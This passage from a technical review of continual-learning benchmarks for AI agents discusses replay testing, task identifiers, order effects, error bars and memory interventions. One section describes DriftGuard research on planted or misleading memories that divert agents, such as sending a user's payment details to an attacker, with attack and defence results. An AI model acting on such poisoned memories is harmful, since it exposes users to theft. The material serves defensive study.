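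Ke and colleagues looked at how the losses happened in another set of streams. When Codex failed a task it had solved with fewer helpers, its choice of helpers had usually changed more than on tasks it still solved (25% compared with 13%). Mostly, it had stopped calling helpers that contributed to the earlier success, rather than started calling new, irrelevant ones.

These memory-free runs are a control for the runs in which agents carry memories forward. In those runs, the memory and the harness change together, so a falling score on old tasks could come from either. If the score falls just as much without memory, the growing harness is the more likely cause.

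The runs with memory show why retention and new learning need separate scores. On the tool streams built from Agents' Last Exam, GEPA, which rewrites the agent's instructions, and Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness code, both improved the agent's results on earlier tasks. But practising at each new stage lowered their scores on that stage's own test tasks, by 28.5% and 11.1% respectively in relative terms. Both methods passed only about 11% of the tasks overall.

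### Continual Learning Bench's substitute

Continual Learning Bench doesn't test saved copies. Asawa and colleagues try to get similar information from the original run by dividing the gain into two parts. They divide each sequence into variants, which are stretches with the same conditions, such as the questions before and after the database migration. The first instance of each variant shows how well the agent copes with new conditions using only what it already knows. They call the gain on these instances stability, and the gain on all the others plasticity:

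stability = f₁ × (mean gain on first instances) / headroom

plasticity = f₂ × (mean gain on other instances) / headroom

Here f₁ and f₂ are the shares of instances in each group, and headroom is the maximum average score minus the memory-wiped average. The two parts add up to the normalised gain.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability, though it adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, showed almost no stability. Asawa and colleagues take this to mean that most of these systems' gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

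The split needs no extra runs, but it rests on very little data. If each stage in the published schedules counts as a variant, only 20 of the benchmark's 301 instances are first instances. Six of those open a sequence, when the agent has no experience and its expected gain is zero. That leaves 14 instances in each run to measure stability, and the database task has only one of them, the first question after the migration.

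At least one published figure also seems to use a different formula, presumably one that leaves out the weight f₁. Asawa and colleagues report a stability of 13.5% for Opus 4.7 in the radio task. Only 3 of the 90 scans in that task are first scans, so the figure could not be much above 4% if the weight were included.

Even with more data, stability would not measure retention. The first instance after a switch tests whether old knowledge helps under new conditions, not whether the agent can still do the old work. When the coding task moves from one library to another, an agent that remembers the first library perfectly may gain nothing from it. Plasticity also fails to separate new learning from old knowledge. Most of what an agent learns about the database stays true after the migration, so a correct answer to question 30 may depend on something it learned at question 5, yet the formula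 counts that answer as plasticity.

The poker task contains a better test of retention because two opponents return. The agent plays hands 1 to 20 against an opponent who calls every bet, and meets the same opponent again in hands 51 to 60. An aggressive opponent from hands 21 to 50 returns for hands 96 to 120. An agent that remembers how to beat these opponents should do well as soon as they return.

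Ten hands of poker are a small sample, though, and the cards are different the second time. The agent also keeps learning, so by the fifth hand it may have worked out the opponent's strategy again. With held-out replay, a tester could save the agent after hand 20 and again after hand 50, then have both versions play the same hands against the first opponent. The tester could use as many hands as the comparison needed, playing each one with a new copy of the saved agent and deleting that copy afterward.

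### How many benchmarks use the full procedure

Of the five benchmarks compared here, only SeqMem-Eval uses full held-out replay. It tests the model with memories from several save points on the same unseen tasks, under the same conditions, and doesn't let the model learn from those tasks. Most of the tasks are short questions and coding problems rather than long pieces of work.

| Benchmark | Copies it tests | Test tasks | Main gap |
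|---|---|---|---|
| SeqMem-Eval | Many save points | Unseen, earlier and unrelated | Mostly short problems |
| EvoHarnessBench | One per stage | Unseen tasks from that stage and earlier ones | The harness changes between tests |
| EmbodiedCLBench | Before and after practice | Unseen advanced tasks | No test of retention |
| AgentCL | After a stream | Tasks outside the stream | Can't show when the agent improved |
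| Continual Learning Bench | None | Later instances in the same run | No fixed test set |

Zhang and colleagues' shopping experiment also meets the definition, but it is a study of particular memory systems rather than a standard test that others can enter.

### Environments that can't be restored

Full replay is uncommon partly because testers must return the environment to an earlier state. They can restore a database or a code repository from a copy, but they can't unsend an email to a customer or return a public website to last month's version.

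Benchmark designers get around this by building environments that they control completely. *EmbodiedCLBench* works out the possible states of each chore in advance and stores them as a graph, with a picture for every state. The agent moves through this graph without running the original simulator, and the same choice always leads to the same result. The date also has to be controlled, because an agent restored from a save made in June may behave oddly if its computer's clock shows December. *SCLATE* supplies a simulated clock that lets unmodified agents work through 30 simulated workdays.

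The model can also be hard to preserve. When an agent uses a company's hosted model, the tester can save the agent's notes but not the model's weights, and the company may change or withdraw the model. Running all the saved copies together at the end reduces this problem because they all use the same version of the model, though an older version may have written some of the notes.

### Leaks and costs

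Test tasks can leak into the agent's memory if the tester doesn't delete everything the agent saved during the test. An agent may store notes in an online memory service as well as in its own folder. If the tester restores only the folder, later copies can look up what earlier ones learned during the test. One way to check is to run the same saved copy through the whole test twice. If it does reliably better the second time, some information from the first run has survived the reset.

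Developers can also leak the test unintentionally. If they keep adjusting a memory system until it does well on the held-out tasks, those tasks have in effect become practice material, even though the agent never stored them.

Few benchmarks use full replay, probably mainly because it takes so many extra task attempts. Suppose a tester runs an agent through 40 tasks five times, which takes 200 attempts. Saving the agent at five points in each run and testing every copy on 40 fixed tasks adds another 1,000. Measuring forgetting in full takes even more, because the tester has to retry each old task with every later version of the memory, which means up to 780 retests in each 40-task run.

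Dong and colleagues reduce the amount of testing by retesting only at chosen intervals. This works well if the agent changes slowly, but it misses any ability that appears and disappears between two save points. A tester with a limited number of runs might do better to test the fresh agent, one copy from the middle and the final one, and to use the remaining runs for more test tasks.

### Fixed tests that go out of date

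Concept drift raises a harder problem, because a fixed test can reward outdated knowledge. In the database task, the current electronics prices are in the column "prc" before the migration and in "prc_v2" afterwards. If the tester restores the old database for every test, an agent that has correctly switched to the new column will get an error and lose points, which looks like forgetting in the table of scores.

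Testing every copy on the new database has the opposite fault. The early copies have never seen that database, so they will do badly even if they had learned everything they could at the time.

A tester can run every copy on both versions of the database, each with its own correct answers, to measure what the agent has kept and whether it has adapted to the migration. A late copy that fails on the old version but does well on the new one has probably replaced its old knowledge, while one that fails on both has lost that knowledge without replacing it. Questions whose answers and columns didn't change belong in a separate group, since the migration gives the agent no reason to get worse at them.

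## Stable task identifiers, task order and chance

Comparing an agent with its memory-wiped copy, or with an earlier saved copy, only works if both attempt the same tasks. Testers can check this with stable task identifiers, which are permanent labels that tie each score to one exact version of a task, wherever it comes in the order. "Question 8" is not a stable identifier, because a shuffle can put a different question in eighth place and an update can change the correct answer.

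### What an identifier must fix

An identifier should cover everything outside the agent that can affect the score: the prompt, the data, the starting state of the environment, any random seed and the version of the scorer. If one of these changes, the instance needs a new identifier.

Asawa and colleagues fix most of them in Continual Learning Bench. Each coding issue starts in a fresh container with the code at a particular commit, and hidden tests judge the patch. In the poker task, a fixed seed deals the cards and the opponents follow fixed rules, so an agent can't beat its wiped copy just by drawing better hands. However, the gain is measured on those 120 hands and could differ on others.

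Prompts are harder to hold constant. The paper's sample prompt for the third poker hand includes a line of "recent history" showing that the agent's opponent kept calling in hands 1 and 2. If the memory-wiped copy receives this line, it has some experience, and the measured gain will probably be too small. If it doesn't, the two copies have different prompts. It's unclear which the benchmark does. The sample prompt for the survival task has a similar problem, since it includes an instruction to use notes from earlier studies, which a wiped copy doesn't have.

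Websites and scorers can also change or fail. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two memory systems on three web-browsing benchmarks. They had to drop tasks from one benchmark because website updates had made them invalid. In another, the map site sometimes failed to load. They also found scoring bugs that marked successful attempts as failures. An agent could fail such a task one day and pass it the next without having learned anything.

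### Four instances in two orders

Suppose a memory-wiped copy scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on instances A, B, C and D. The experienced agent takes them in the order D, C, B, A and scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A tester who pairs the scores by identifier compares the two scores on D, but one who pairs them by position compares the experienced agent's score on D with the wiped copy's score on A, because each comes first in its list.

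| Instance | Score with state | Wiped score, same instance | True gain | Wiped score, same position | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The total gain is 0.6 whether or not the pairing is right, because it is one sum minus another, so a correct total doesn't show that the pairing was right. The learning curve does depend on the pairing. The gain rises from 0 to 0.3 with the correct pairing but falls from 0.6 to −0.3 with the wrong one, as if the agent's memory had degraded.

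Wrong pairing also distorts the standard error of the average gain. For n instances, this is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual gains. Here it is 0.065 with the correct pairing and 0.19 with the wrong one, because correct pairing cancels much of the difference in difficulty between instances. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question partly for this reason.

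Continual Learning Bench's rollouts can take the instances in different orders, so to plot gain against position, a tester has to subtract each instance's own wiped score before averaging the rollouts.

### Labels the agent can see

Evaluators need task identifiers, but agents shouldn't see them. Suppose an agent saves the note "Q-8: 18,743". If Q-8 comes up again in a replay, the agent can look up the answer without knowing anything about the database.

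Some prompts in Continual Learning Bench contain labels. A sample radio scan has the ID "bsm-0007" and the heading "Scan 7/90". The ID is harmless within a rollout, where each scan appears only once, but it would be a problem if a tester replayed old scans or if some of the agent's memory survived into the next rollout. Position numbers carry a different risk because the benchmark's schedule is public, and a future model could learn from its training data that the database changes after question 20.

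The poker task keeps the two kinds of label separate. In the paper, the heading of the sample hand names the type of opponent, which the agent is supposed to work out, but the prompt identifies the hand only by its number.

Hiding the label isn't enough if the tester repeats a question word for word, because an agent can look up the question itself.

Older research on continual learning drew a related distinction between task-aware and task-agnostic agents, though a "task" there was usually a whole environment or skill rather than a single problem. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022) explain in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that receives a task label may memorise a separate solution for each task. Without a label, it has to infer the task from what happens. In their example, a robot with labels could remember the best way to handle each object, but without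 them it would need a general method that it adjusts by feel.

Agents do not always need task identifiers to perform well. In simulated robot-arm tasks, Caccia and colleagues found that a task-agnostic agent learning tasks in sequence could match a version trained on all of them together, although researchers often treat task-aware agents as a soft upper limit for task-agnostic ones. *CL Gym* (2021), a software library for continual-learning experiments, supports both settings by letting testers hide the task identifiers from the learning algorithm.

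An agent benchmark can label both environments and individual questions. Telling an agent that its database has migrated identifies the environment without revealing any answers, but a label on an individual question can let the agent look up a stored answer.

### A score that changed without explanation

Opus 4.7 with full history has an average normalised reward of 10.2% in the June paper and 18.3% on the public leaderboard from Asawa and colleagues. Opus's average gain is 19.5% in both places, its cost is the same to within rounding, and its radio scores match to three decimal places. The average rewards of the other eleven systems have also changed, and Opus has moved from fifth place to fourth. The leaderboard includes no explanation for these changes.

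The survival task may explain why the leaderboard figures differ from the paper's. In the paper, Opus scored so far below the fixed baseline on this task that its average reward dropped by 8.3 points, and its leaderboard figure is 8.1 points higher. The task also lowered the GPT-5.4 notepad's average gain by about 8 points, and that gain is 7.8 points higher on the leaderboard. Asawa and colleagues may therefore have rerun or rescored the task. They can't simply have set its contribution to zero, because that would have raised the reward of Sonnet 4.6 with full history by 1.7 points, and its leaderboard figure is 2.7 points lower.

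Version labels on individual scores would show whether a score comes from a new run or a new formula, but the leaderboard labels only the whole collection, as "Task suite 1.0". The same website lists versions 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1 of Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, separately, so readers can see that Opus 5.5's scores of 64.8% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on version 4.1 come from different tests.

### What a different order can do

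Stable identifiers let researchers match each task's scores across different orders, but the order can still change what an agent learns. Ye and colleagues found that order had a large effect on ReasoningBank, a memory system that stores lessons from successes and failures. When the 812 WebArena tasks came in their usual order, an agent running GPT-5-mini solved 54.8% without memory and 56.3% with it, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). In two shuffled orders, the agent scored an average of 4.5 percentage points lower with memory than without it.

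The usual order follows the task numbers, and in at least some parts of the benchmark the low-numbered tasks are easier. In those parts, the agent without memory solved around 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks can fill its memory with working methods before it reaches the hard ones. This probably explains some of the effect, though two shuffles are little evidence. Testers should therefore check whether task numbers track difficulty before using them to set the order.

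A new order can also change which method ranks first. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), three methods learned from the same five episodes in three different orders and were then evaluated on the same held-out test. Each method ranked first under one of the orders. The experimenters kept the random seeds fixed, but this doesn't remove chance, because a new order gives the model different prompts and so different outputs. Some of the changes in rank may therefore be due to chance.

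*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) separates the effect of task order from that of chance on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator. Task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the model's randomness produced 1.1. Because independent variances add, order accounts for 1.8² / (1.8² + 1.1²), or 73%, of the combined variance. Repeating a single order many times would therefore miss most of the variation.

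Order also affects what remains in memory after practice. In *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), agents practised on the same tasks in different orders and then took one fixed programming test with their memories frozen. Their scores still varied. A controller that rejected some memory updates raised the scores and reduced the variation.

*Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports more reassuring results for a system that speeds up agents by predicting their next steps. It tested three task orders on each of six benchmarks, and the best memory setting beat the version without memory in every order. But the best setting was not always the same, and one setting's accuracy on ALFWorld ranged from 38.0% to 42.4% across orders. The version without memory varied by at most 1.6 points. Task order can't affect an agent without memory, so that variation is probably mostly noise from other sources.

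Dong and colleagues used one fixed task order in most of their main experiments, because each new order requires rerunning the whole sequence and all the replays. They found that memory raised scores during the sequence in 39 of 44 combinations, but that result might change with a different order.

Asawa and colleagues shuffle instances within each stretch of constant conditions and average five rollouts. This keeps the database migration after question 20 while varying the order of the questions on either side. They don't shuffle sequences whose exact order the task's designer specified, which is sensible because shuffling can leak answers. In the coding task, for example, each issue comes with the code as it stood at the time, so an agent that worked on a newer issue first could see the fix for an older one. It's unclear whether the coding task has a fixed order.

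### Chance in a single run

Even an agent with no memory gets different scores from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 coding problems of SWE-Bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at each of two randomness settings, 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points.

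Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero didn't remove the variation. Small differences in rounding, or in how a server groups requests, can still change a word. In one case, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

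Short sequences are noisier because luck averages out over fewer problems. If standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on 500 problems becomes about 7.7 percentage points on 19. That would be about 1.5 points per run on Continual Learning Bench's coding task, which has a maximum of 19 points. This is a rough guide, because the models and problems differ.

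### Error bars that leave out the baseline

Asawa and colleagues run the memory-wiped copy only once on each task, reasoning that order can't affect it. But a single run doesn't account for the model's own randomness. In the per-task results, they treat the wiped score as exact, so a system's reward and gain on a task have the same margin of error. For example, Mem0's coding reward is 11.105 ± 1.100, and its gain is 2.980 ± 1.100.

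To get the right margin, suppose a tester runs the agent m times with its state and n times without it. Let σₖ and σ_w be the standard deviations of the total score in the two kinds of run. If luck in one kind of run is independent of luck in the other, the standard error of the gain is

SE = √(σₖ²/m + σ_w²/n).

The published errors leave out the second term. This hardly matters in the radio task, where every wiped copy scored 19.76, but it matters a lot in the coding task. Subtracting gain from reward gives the following scores for wiped copies of GPT-5.4 in five harnesses.

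| Harness | Score with state | Gain | Wiped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 11.58 | 1.58 | 10.00 |
| Full history | 10.14 | 0.69 | 9.45 |
| Notepad | 8.86 | 0.61 | 8.25 |
| Codex | 7.45 | −0.80 | 8.25 |
| Mem0 | 11.11 | 2.98 | 8.13 |

All the harnesses use the same model, but their wiped scores differ by up to 1.9 points, a larger difference than four of the five gains. The harness may affect the score even with an empty memory, for instance because ACE's standard instructions help the model plan. The differences may also be due to chance, and one run per harness is not enough to tell.

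Mem0's published gain is nearly twice ACE's. But if the harness makes no difference to a wiped copy, the best estimate of the baseline is the average of all five scores, 8.8. With that baseline, ACE's gain is 2.8 and Mem0's is 2.3, so ACE ranks higher.

If the harness makes no difference, the five wiped scores are also effectively five runs of the same system, with a standard deviation of 0.85. ACE's gain of 1.58 is nearly nine times its published standard error of 0.18. Including the baseline's variation raises the standard error to 0.87, and the gain is then less than twice the standard error.

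Other tasks have the same problem. GPT-5.4's wiped scores range from 64.5 to 141.9 big blinds in poker and from 0.38 to 1.38 bits in survival forecasting.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

A ranking adds another source of error because it involves many comparisons. Twelve systems form 66 pairs. If they were all equally good, separate tests at the usual 5% level would find about three false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends pairing scores by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. The leaderboard's overall ranking has no error bars. Its top four systems are within 1.3 points of one another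 on reward, while the paper's 95% intervals for the same systems were between ±4.1 and ±9.1.

### Why instances in a rollout are not independent

Five rollouts of 40 questions produce 200 scores, but these contain much less information than 200 independent scores would, because the agent's state carries over from one question to the next within a rollout. If the agent wrongly notes early on that electronics prices are in dollars, it may get every later question about them wrong. In another rollout, the same agent may get the units right from the start.

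Ye and colleagues saw this happen in WebArena's map tasks. When the map site failed to load, an agent sometimes estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier the lesson entered memory, the more often the agent reused it in later tasks.

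This kind of snowballing should make whole runs differ more from one another. Ye and colleagues compared the spread of three runs with and without memory in 24 combinations of memory system and task area. Memory increased the spread in 17 and reduced it in five. On the map tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough measure of spread, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison.

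A standard formula shows how much such links can matter. If any two of the N scores in a rollout have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the variance of a single score. With 40 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 4.9 times what it would be for independent questions. The 40 questions then carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

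The usual remedy is to treat each rollout as a single observation, as Asawa and colleagues do when they calculate errors across rollouts. But five observations give a poor estimate of the spread. If the rollout totals follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. This may be one reason the published standard errors for GPT-5.4 on the coding task vary so much, from 0.18 with ACE to 1.96 with full history.

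### How many rollouts are enough

The number of rollouts needed depends on the size of the gain and the amount of noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the 5% level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × (σₖ² + σ_w²) / δ²

runs of each kind, with state and without. Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use the same method to compare two agents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that a difference of two points takes nine runs per agent and a difference of one point takes 36.

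For the coding task in Continual Learning Bench, the median standard deviation between rollouts with state is about 1.5 points. If the standard deviation for wiped runs is 0.85 points, detecting a gain of two points takes about six runs of each kind, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 24. Ten of the twelve published coding gains are less than two points from zero, so five rollouts with state and one wiped run are too few to detect most of them. Comparing the gains of two systems takes about twice as many runs of each kind per system, because both gains are uncertain.

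Running 24 rollouts with state is affordable for cheaper systems. One pass through the coding task cost $2.60 with Mem0 and $15.70 with ACE, so 24 would cost about $62 or $377.

With only one wiped run, extra rollouts with state soon stop helping, because they don't reduce the error in the baseline. Even with unlimited rollouts, a coding gain would have to be about 2.4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Four more wiped runs would cut the standard error of ACE's gain from 0.87 to 0.42. They would also help show whether the harness matters. If wiped runs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.85, about four runs in each harness would usually be enough to detect a true difference as large as the one between ACE's and Mem0's baselines.

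## Testing whether the agent used its experience

With enough runs, a tester can show that an agent's gain isn't luck, but not which part of the agent's memory helped. To find out, the tester can restore a saved copy of the agent, change one thing in its memory, and have the changed and unchanged copies do the same task.

### Three ways to change a memory

Suppose an agent's notes on a database include the line "electronics prices are in cents". A tester deletes the line and gives both copies the next question about electronics prices. The effect of a memory m is

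e(m) = J(A) − J(A without m),

where A is the agent's saved state and J is its expected score on a fixed set of tasks. If e(m) is positive, the agent relied on the note. If it is zero, the agent may have ignored the note, but it may also have stored the same fact elsewhere or checked the column for itself. When two notes state the same fact, deleting either one may have no effect, even if deleting both would ruin the answer. The effects of single deletions therefore needn't add up to the total gain.

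Deleting a note also shortens the context. A tester can avoid this by replacing the note with irrelevant text of equal length, much like the scrambled memory in the earlier table of rival explanations.

A third option is to shuffle the outcomes. If the agent's history records that method A scored 0.9 and method B scored 0.1, the tester can swap the two scores. The history keeps the same length, words and numbers, but an agent that follows it would now choose the worse method.

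| Change | If the agent does worse | If nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one memory | It relied on that memory | It ignored the memory, had the fact elsewhere or didn't need it |
| Swap in irrelevant text of equal length | The original content helped, or the new text distracted it | Any benefit came from something other than the content |
| Swap outcomes between attempts | It follows the recorded outcomes | It ignores the outcomes, or the swap didn't change which method looks best |

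These conclusions hold only if nothing but the target changed and both copies started with the same files, environment and model version. The first condition can easily fail with a memory store that fetches the ten most relevant items, because deleting one of them brings in an eleventh. The tester also has to run each version several times to allow for chance.

### Swapping the scores

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, turned outcome swapping into a general procedure:

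1. Take a history of past attempts, each recording an action and its score.
2. Change one relationship in the history and leave the rest alone.
3. Have the agent's memory system process the changed history, from the same initial state each time.
4. Give every version of the agent the same later tasks, with the same scorer, and compare the choices and scores.

The procedure changes the history before the memory system processes it, so it tests both what the agent stores and how the agent uses what it stored. Editing a finished note tests only how the agent uses the note.

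ReplayLens also moves whole records to new places in the history, keeping each action with its score. Suppose an agent chooses method A, which has a higher score than method B and is listed first. If the agent compares scores, only swapping the scores should make it choose B. If it picks the first method listed, only moving B's record ahead of A's should make it choose B.

The second test has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a memory system only adds up a contribution from each record:

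S = s₀ + Σ φ(kₜ, uₜ),

where s₀ is the initial state, kₜ is the action in record t and uₜ is its score. The sum is the same in any order, so moving intact records can't affect the agent's later choices. If the choices do change by more than chance, the memory system must be sensitive to order.

Xu and colleagues showed that ordinary tests can miss an agent's sensitivity to the order of its records. They trained five pairs of small memory systems, in which one system added up its records and the other read them in sequence. The two systems in each pair made the same choices as each other both with the original history and with no history, so comparing each with a memory-wiped copy would not have distinguished them. Moving records without altering their contents changed none of the first system's choices but 54% to 80% of the second's.

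In the main test of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose among four ways of selecting training examples for a simple classifier. The classifier diagnosed breast tumours or predicted wine quality. Each history had 24 records of earlier choices and their scores. Xu and colleagues made each request twice, then subtracted the disagreement between choices on identical requests from the disagreement between choices made with different histories.

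| Change to the history | Choices that changed, after subtracting noise |
|---|---|
| Swap scores between actions | 81% |
| Move intact records | 0% |
| Rename the actions in both the history and the list of options | 0% |
| Rename the actions in the history only | 100% |

Astra always chose the method with the highest average score in the history, even when the scores were false. Swapping scores left 19% of choices unchanged because the same method still had the highest average. Xu and colleagues designed the histories so that simpler rules, such as copying the latest record or picking the highest single score, would often pick a different method.

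Smaller or older models also responded more to swapped scores than to moved records. The gap was narrowest for Qwen3-8B, which changed 25% of its choices after a swap and 15% after a move. Xu and colleagues tested it under a different protocol, so the figures don't show that small models in general depend more on order.

In a secondary control, Xu and colleagues fitted a simple program on 24 streams of simulated research decisions, such as which hypotheses to screen, then froze it and tested it on 24 others. Shuffling the action names in the history lowered later scores by 0.012 more when the recorded scores were left in place than when they were also shuffled (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020). Reordering intact records changed no choices, but the program ignores order by design. It also isn't a language model, so although the control supports the test procedure, it is little evidence about how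 agents use experience.

### Using experience without gaining much

Astra clearly used the recorded scores, but they helped very little. In a related experiment on the same kind of choice, average utility was about 0.673 with memory and 0.669 without. The four methods apparently produced classifiers of similar quality, so choosing the best one made little difference. An intervention can therefore show that an agent depends on its experience even when the gain is close to zero.

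Relying on false records can do much more damage. In another experiment, Astra received the results of eight trials, ran three new ones and submitted a final design. With the true history, its average score was 0.618, barely above the 0.610 of a program that ran three random trials and submitted the best design it had seen. With swapped scores, Astra's average fell to 0.359 and the random program's to 0.443. Three new trials weren't enough to correct the false history, perhaps because the best false score was still higher than any of the new results.

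Astra recovered better when fixing bugs. Xu and colleagues gave it twelve candidate patches for each of 24 bugs, along with the results of four earlier attempts. Swapping those results changed Astra's first choice in 60% of cases but its final choice in only 17%. Its score on hidden tests fell from 1.0 to 0.875. Astra could apply patches before submitting one, which probably exposed many of the false results. A tester who looked only at the final patch would have greatly underestimated the influence of the old results.

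Xu and colleagues also found a risk in restoring an agent from its log. One memory system kept only the last 16 records it received. When the researchers loaded the same log in a different order, different records survived and 57% of later choices changed, after subtracting noise. A tester who wants two copies to start in the same state should therefore save the finished memory as well as the log that produced it.

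### Rerunning from the same moment

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used paired reruns to find memories that cause harm. They call this harm "memory drift", which is narrower than behavioural drift because it covers only cases where a planted or misleading memory diverts the agent. In their example, an agent booking a flight follows an ordinary-looking memory and sends the payment details to an attacker.

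Pan and colleagues save the agent's state just before an action and continue from that point in two branches. One branch keeps the original memories. In the other, a language model rewrites one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. They check whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or turned a failed task into a success. They repeat each comparison three times and accept the majority result.

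This is too slow to do while an agent is serving users, because every retrieved memory needs its own rerun. So Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model on the results to predict, before the agent acts, which memories are dangerous. The table shows how well the smaller model did when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of safe memories. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

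| Test set | Memories that cause drift | Found by DriftGuard | Found by Claude Opus 5 | DriftGuard's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6% | 67% | 53% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 73% | 56% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4% | 55% | 40% | 19% |

DriftGuard was better at judging the memories than Opus 5 prompted with a few examples. But memories that cause drift are rare, so most of DriftGuard's flags at this threshold would still be false alarms.

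The system worked well as a defence. In one test with dormant planted memories, it cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3% and raised task success from 12% to 56%. When Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold so far that the system rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed, which suggests that the agents needed information that the rewrites removed.

That collapse also casts doubt on the assumption that a rewrite removes only the harmful part of a memory. Pan and colleagues discard pairs that visibly violate this assumption, so their causal estimates apply only to the pairs they keep. They also assume that the two branches don't affect each other and that both start from the same snapshot, with the same random seed and tool state.

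A shared seed doesn't make the branches fully comparable, because the model may produce different words as soon as the prompts differ. If a harmless rewrite changes the next action by chance 20% of the time, at least two of three comparisons will show a change about 10% of the time, which is as common as real drift in these test sets. Rerunning the unchanged branch and comparing the runs, as Xu and colleagues did, would show how much chance variation to expect.

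For a learning benchmark, the paired reruns are more useful than the detector. Pan and colleagues count any relevant change in the agent's next action, but they count a changed outcome only if it is an improvement, such as a prevented attack. A tester looking for learning would also count cases where changing a memory turns success into failure. Testing one memory at a time misses memories that matter only in combination, a limitation Pan and colleagues acknowledge.

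### Good notes that go unused

An agent can store what it needs and still fail to use it. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests this with puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Its main stream has 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The agent sees a label for the rule, which should make the relevant note easy to find.

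The agent can submit an answer or ask for a worked example of the rule. Each example or wrong answer costs one point, and failing a puzzle costs the full budget of 16. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it 100 new puzzles based on the same rules. They compare its spending with that of the same system with its memory wiped:

share saved = (wiped spending − experienced spending) / wiped spending.

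If the wiped copy uses 50% of its budget and the experienced copy uses 30%, experience has cut budget use by 40%. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a more capable one, GLM-5.3 Flash.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps its own notes | −1% | 12% |
| Agent also has instructions to save and reuse a program for each rule | 3% | 74% |
| Software stores worked examples and replays them | 37% | 44% |
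| Software stores a program for each rule and runs it | 65% | 81% |

Replaying old examples worked better than letting either model manage its own notes. Qwen saved 65% when software automatically stored and ran the programs it wrote, so it could evidently write useful ones. But it saved almost nothing when it had to manage the programs itself, even with detailed instructions.

Lenton and colleagues then gave Qwen notes that GLM had written under those instructions. Qwen saved only 1% with GLM's notes alone but 34% when it also received the instructions, so it needed both good notes and guidance on using them. Because the savings are measured against a memory-wiped copy, they shouldn't include help the instructions would give without any notes.

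Training worked better than notes for Qwen. When Lenton and colleagues updated Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's moves, it saved 57% on familiar rules and 29% on rules it had never seen. Notes and stored programs saved little or nothing on unseen rules. But GLM was a stronger model and had expert instructions, so these figures don't measure how much Qwen could have learned from its own experience.

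### The fifteenth patient study

The survival-forecasting failure in Continual Learning Bench is harder to diagnose. When the fifteenth study lacked the columns that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups, the agent gave all 28 groups the same estimates. But it did use some of its experience. It recognised the study's design and reused a model from an earlier study of the same type.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that the agent had relevant notes but failed to apply them. They cite descriptions of the missing columns from the first, fifth and ninth studies, and a comment in which the agent refers to detailed survival data from the second study. But column descriptions don't show how long patients with a trait survive, so the notes may have lacked the figures the agent needed.

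A tester could restore the agent just before the fifteenth study and add a note with good survival estimates for some of the 28 groups. If the agent still gave every group the same estimate, it would be failing to use its notes. If its forecasts improved, the original notes were probably missing something or hard to interpret. The transcript alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

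### A faster start without a better finish

Experience can also help with one part of a task and not another. The benchmark in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* has agents build machine-learning models, usually with 30 minutes per task. It compares stateful and stateless runs on sequences of three to five related tasks. It uses hidden data to score the first working model, the search for better ones and the final choice separately.

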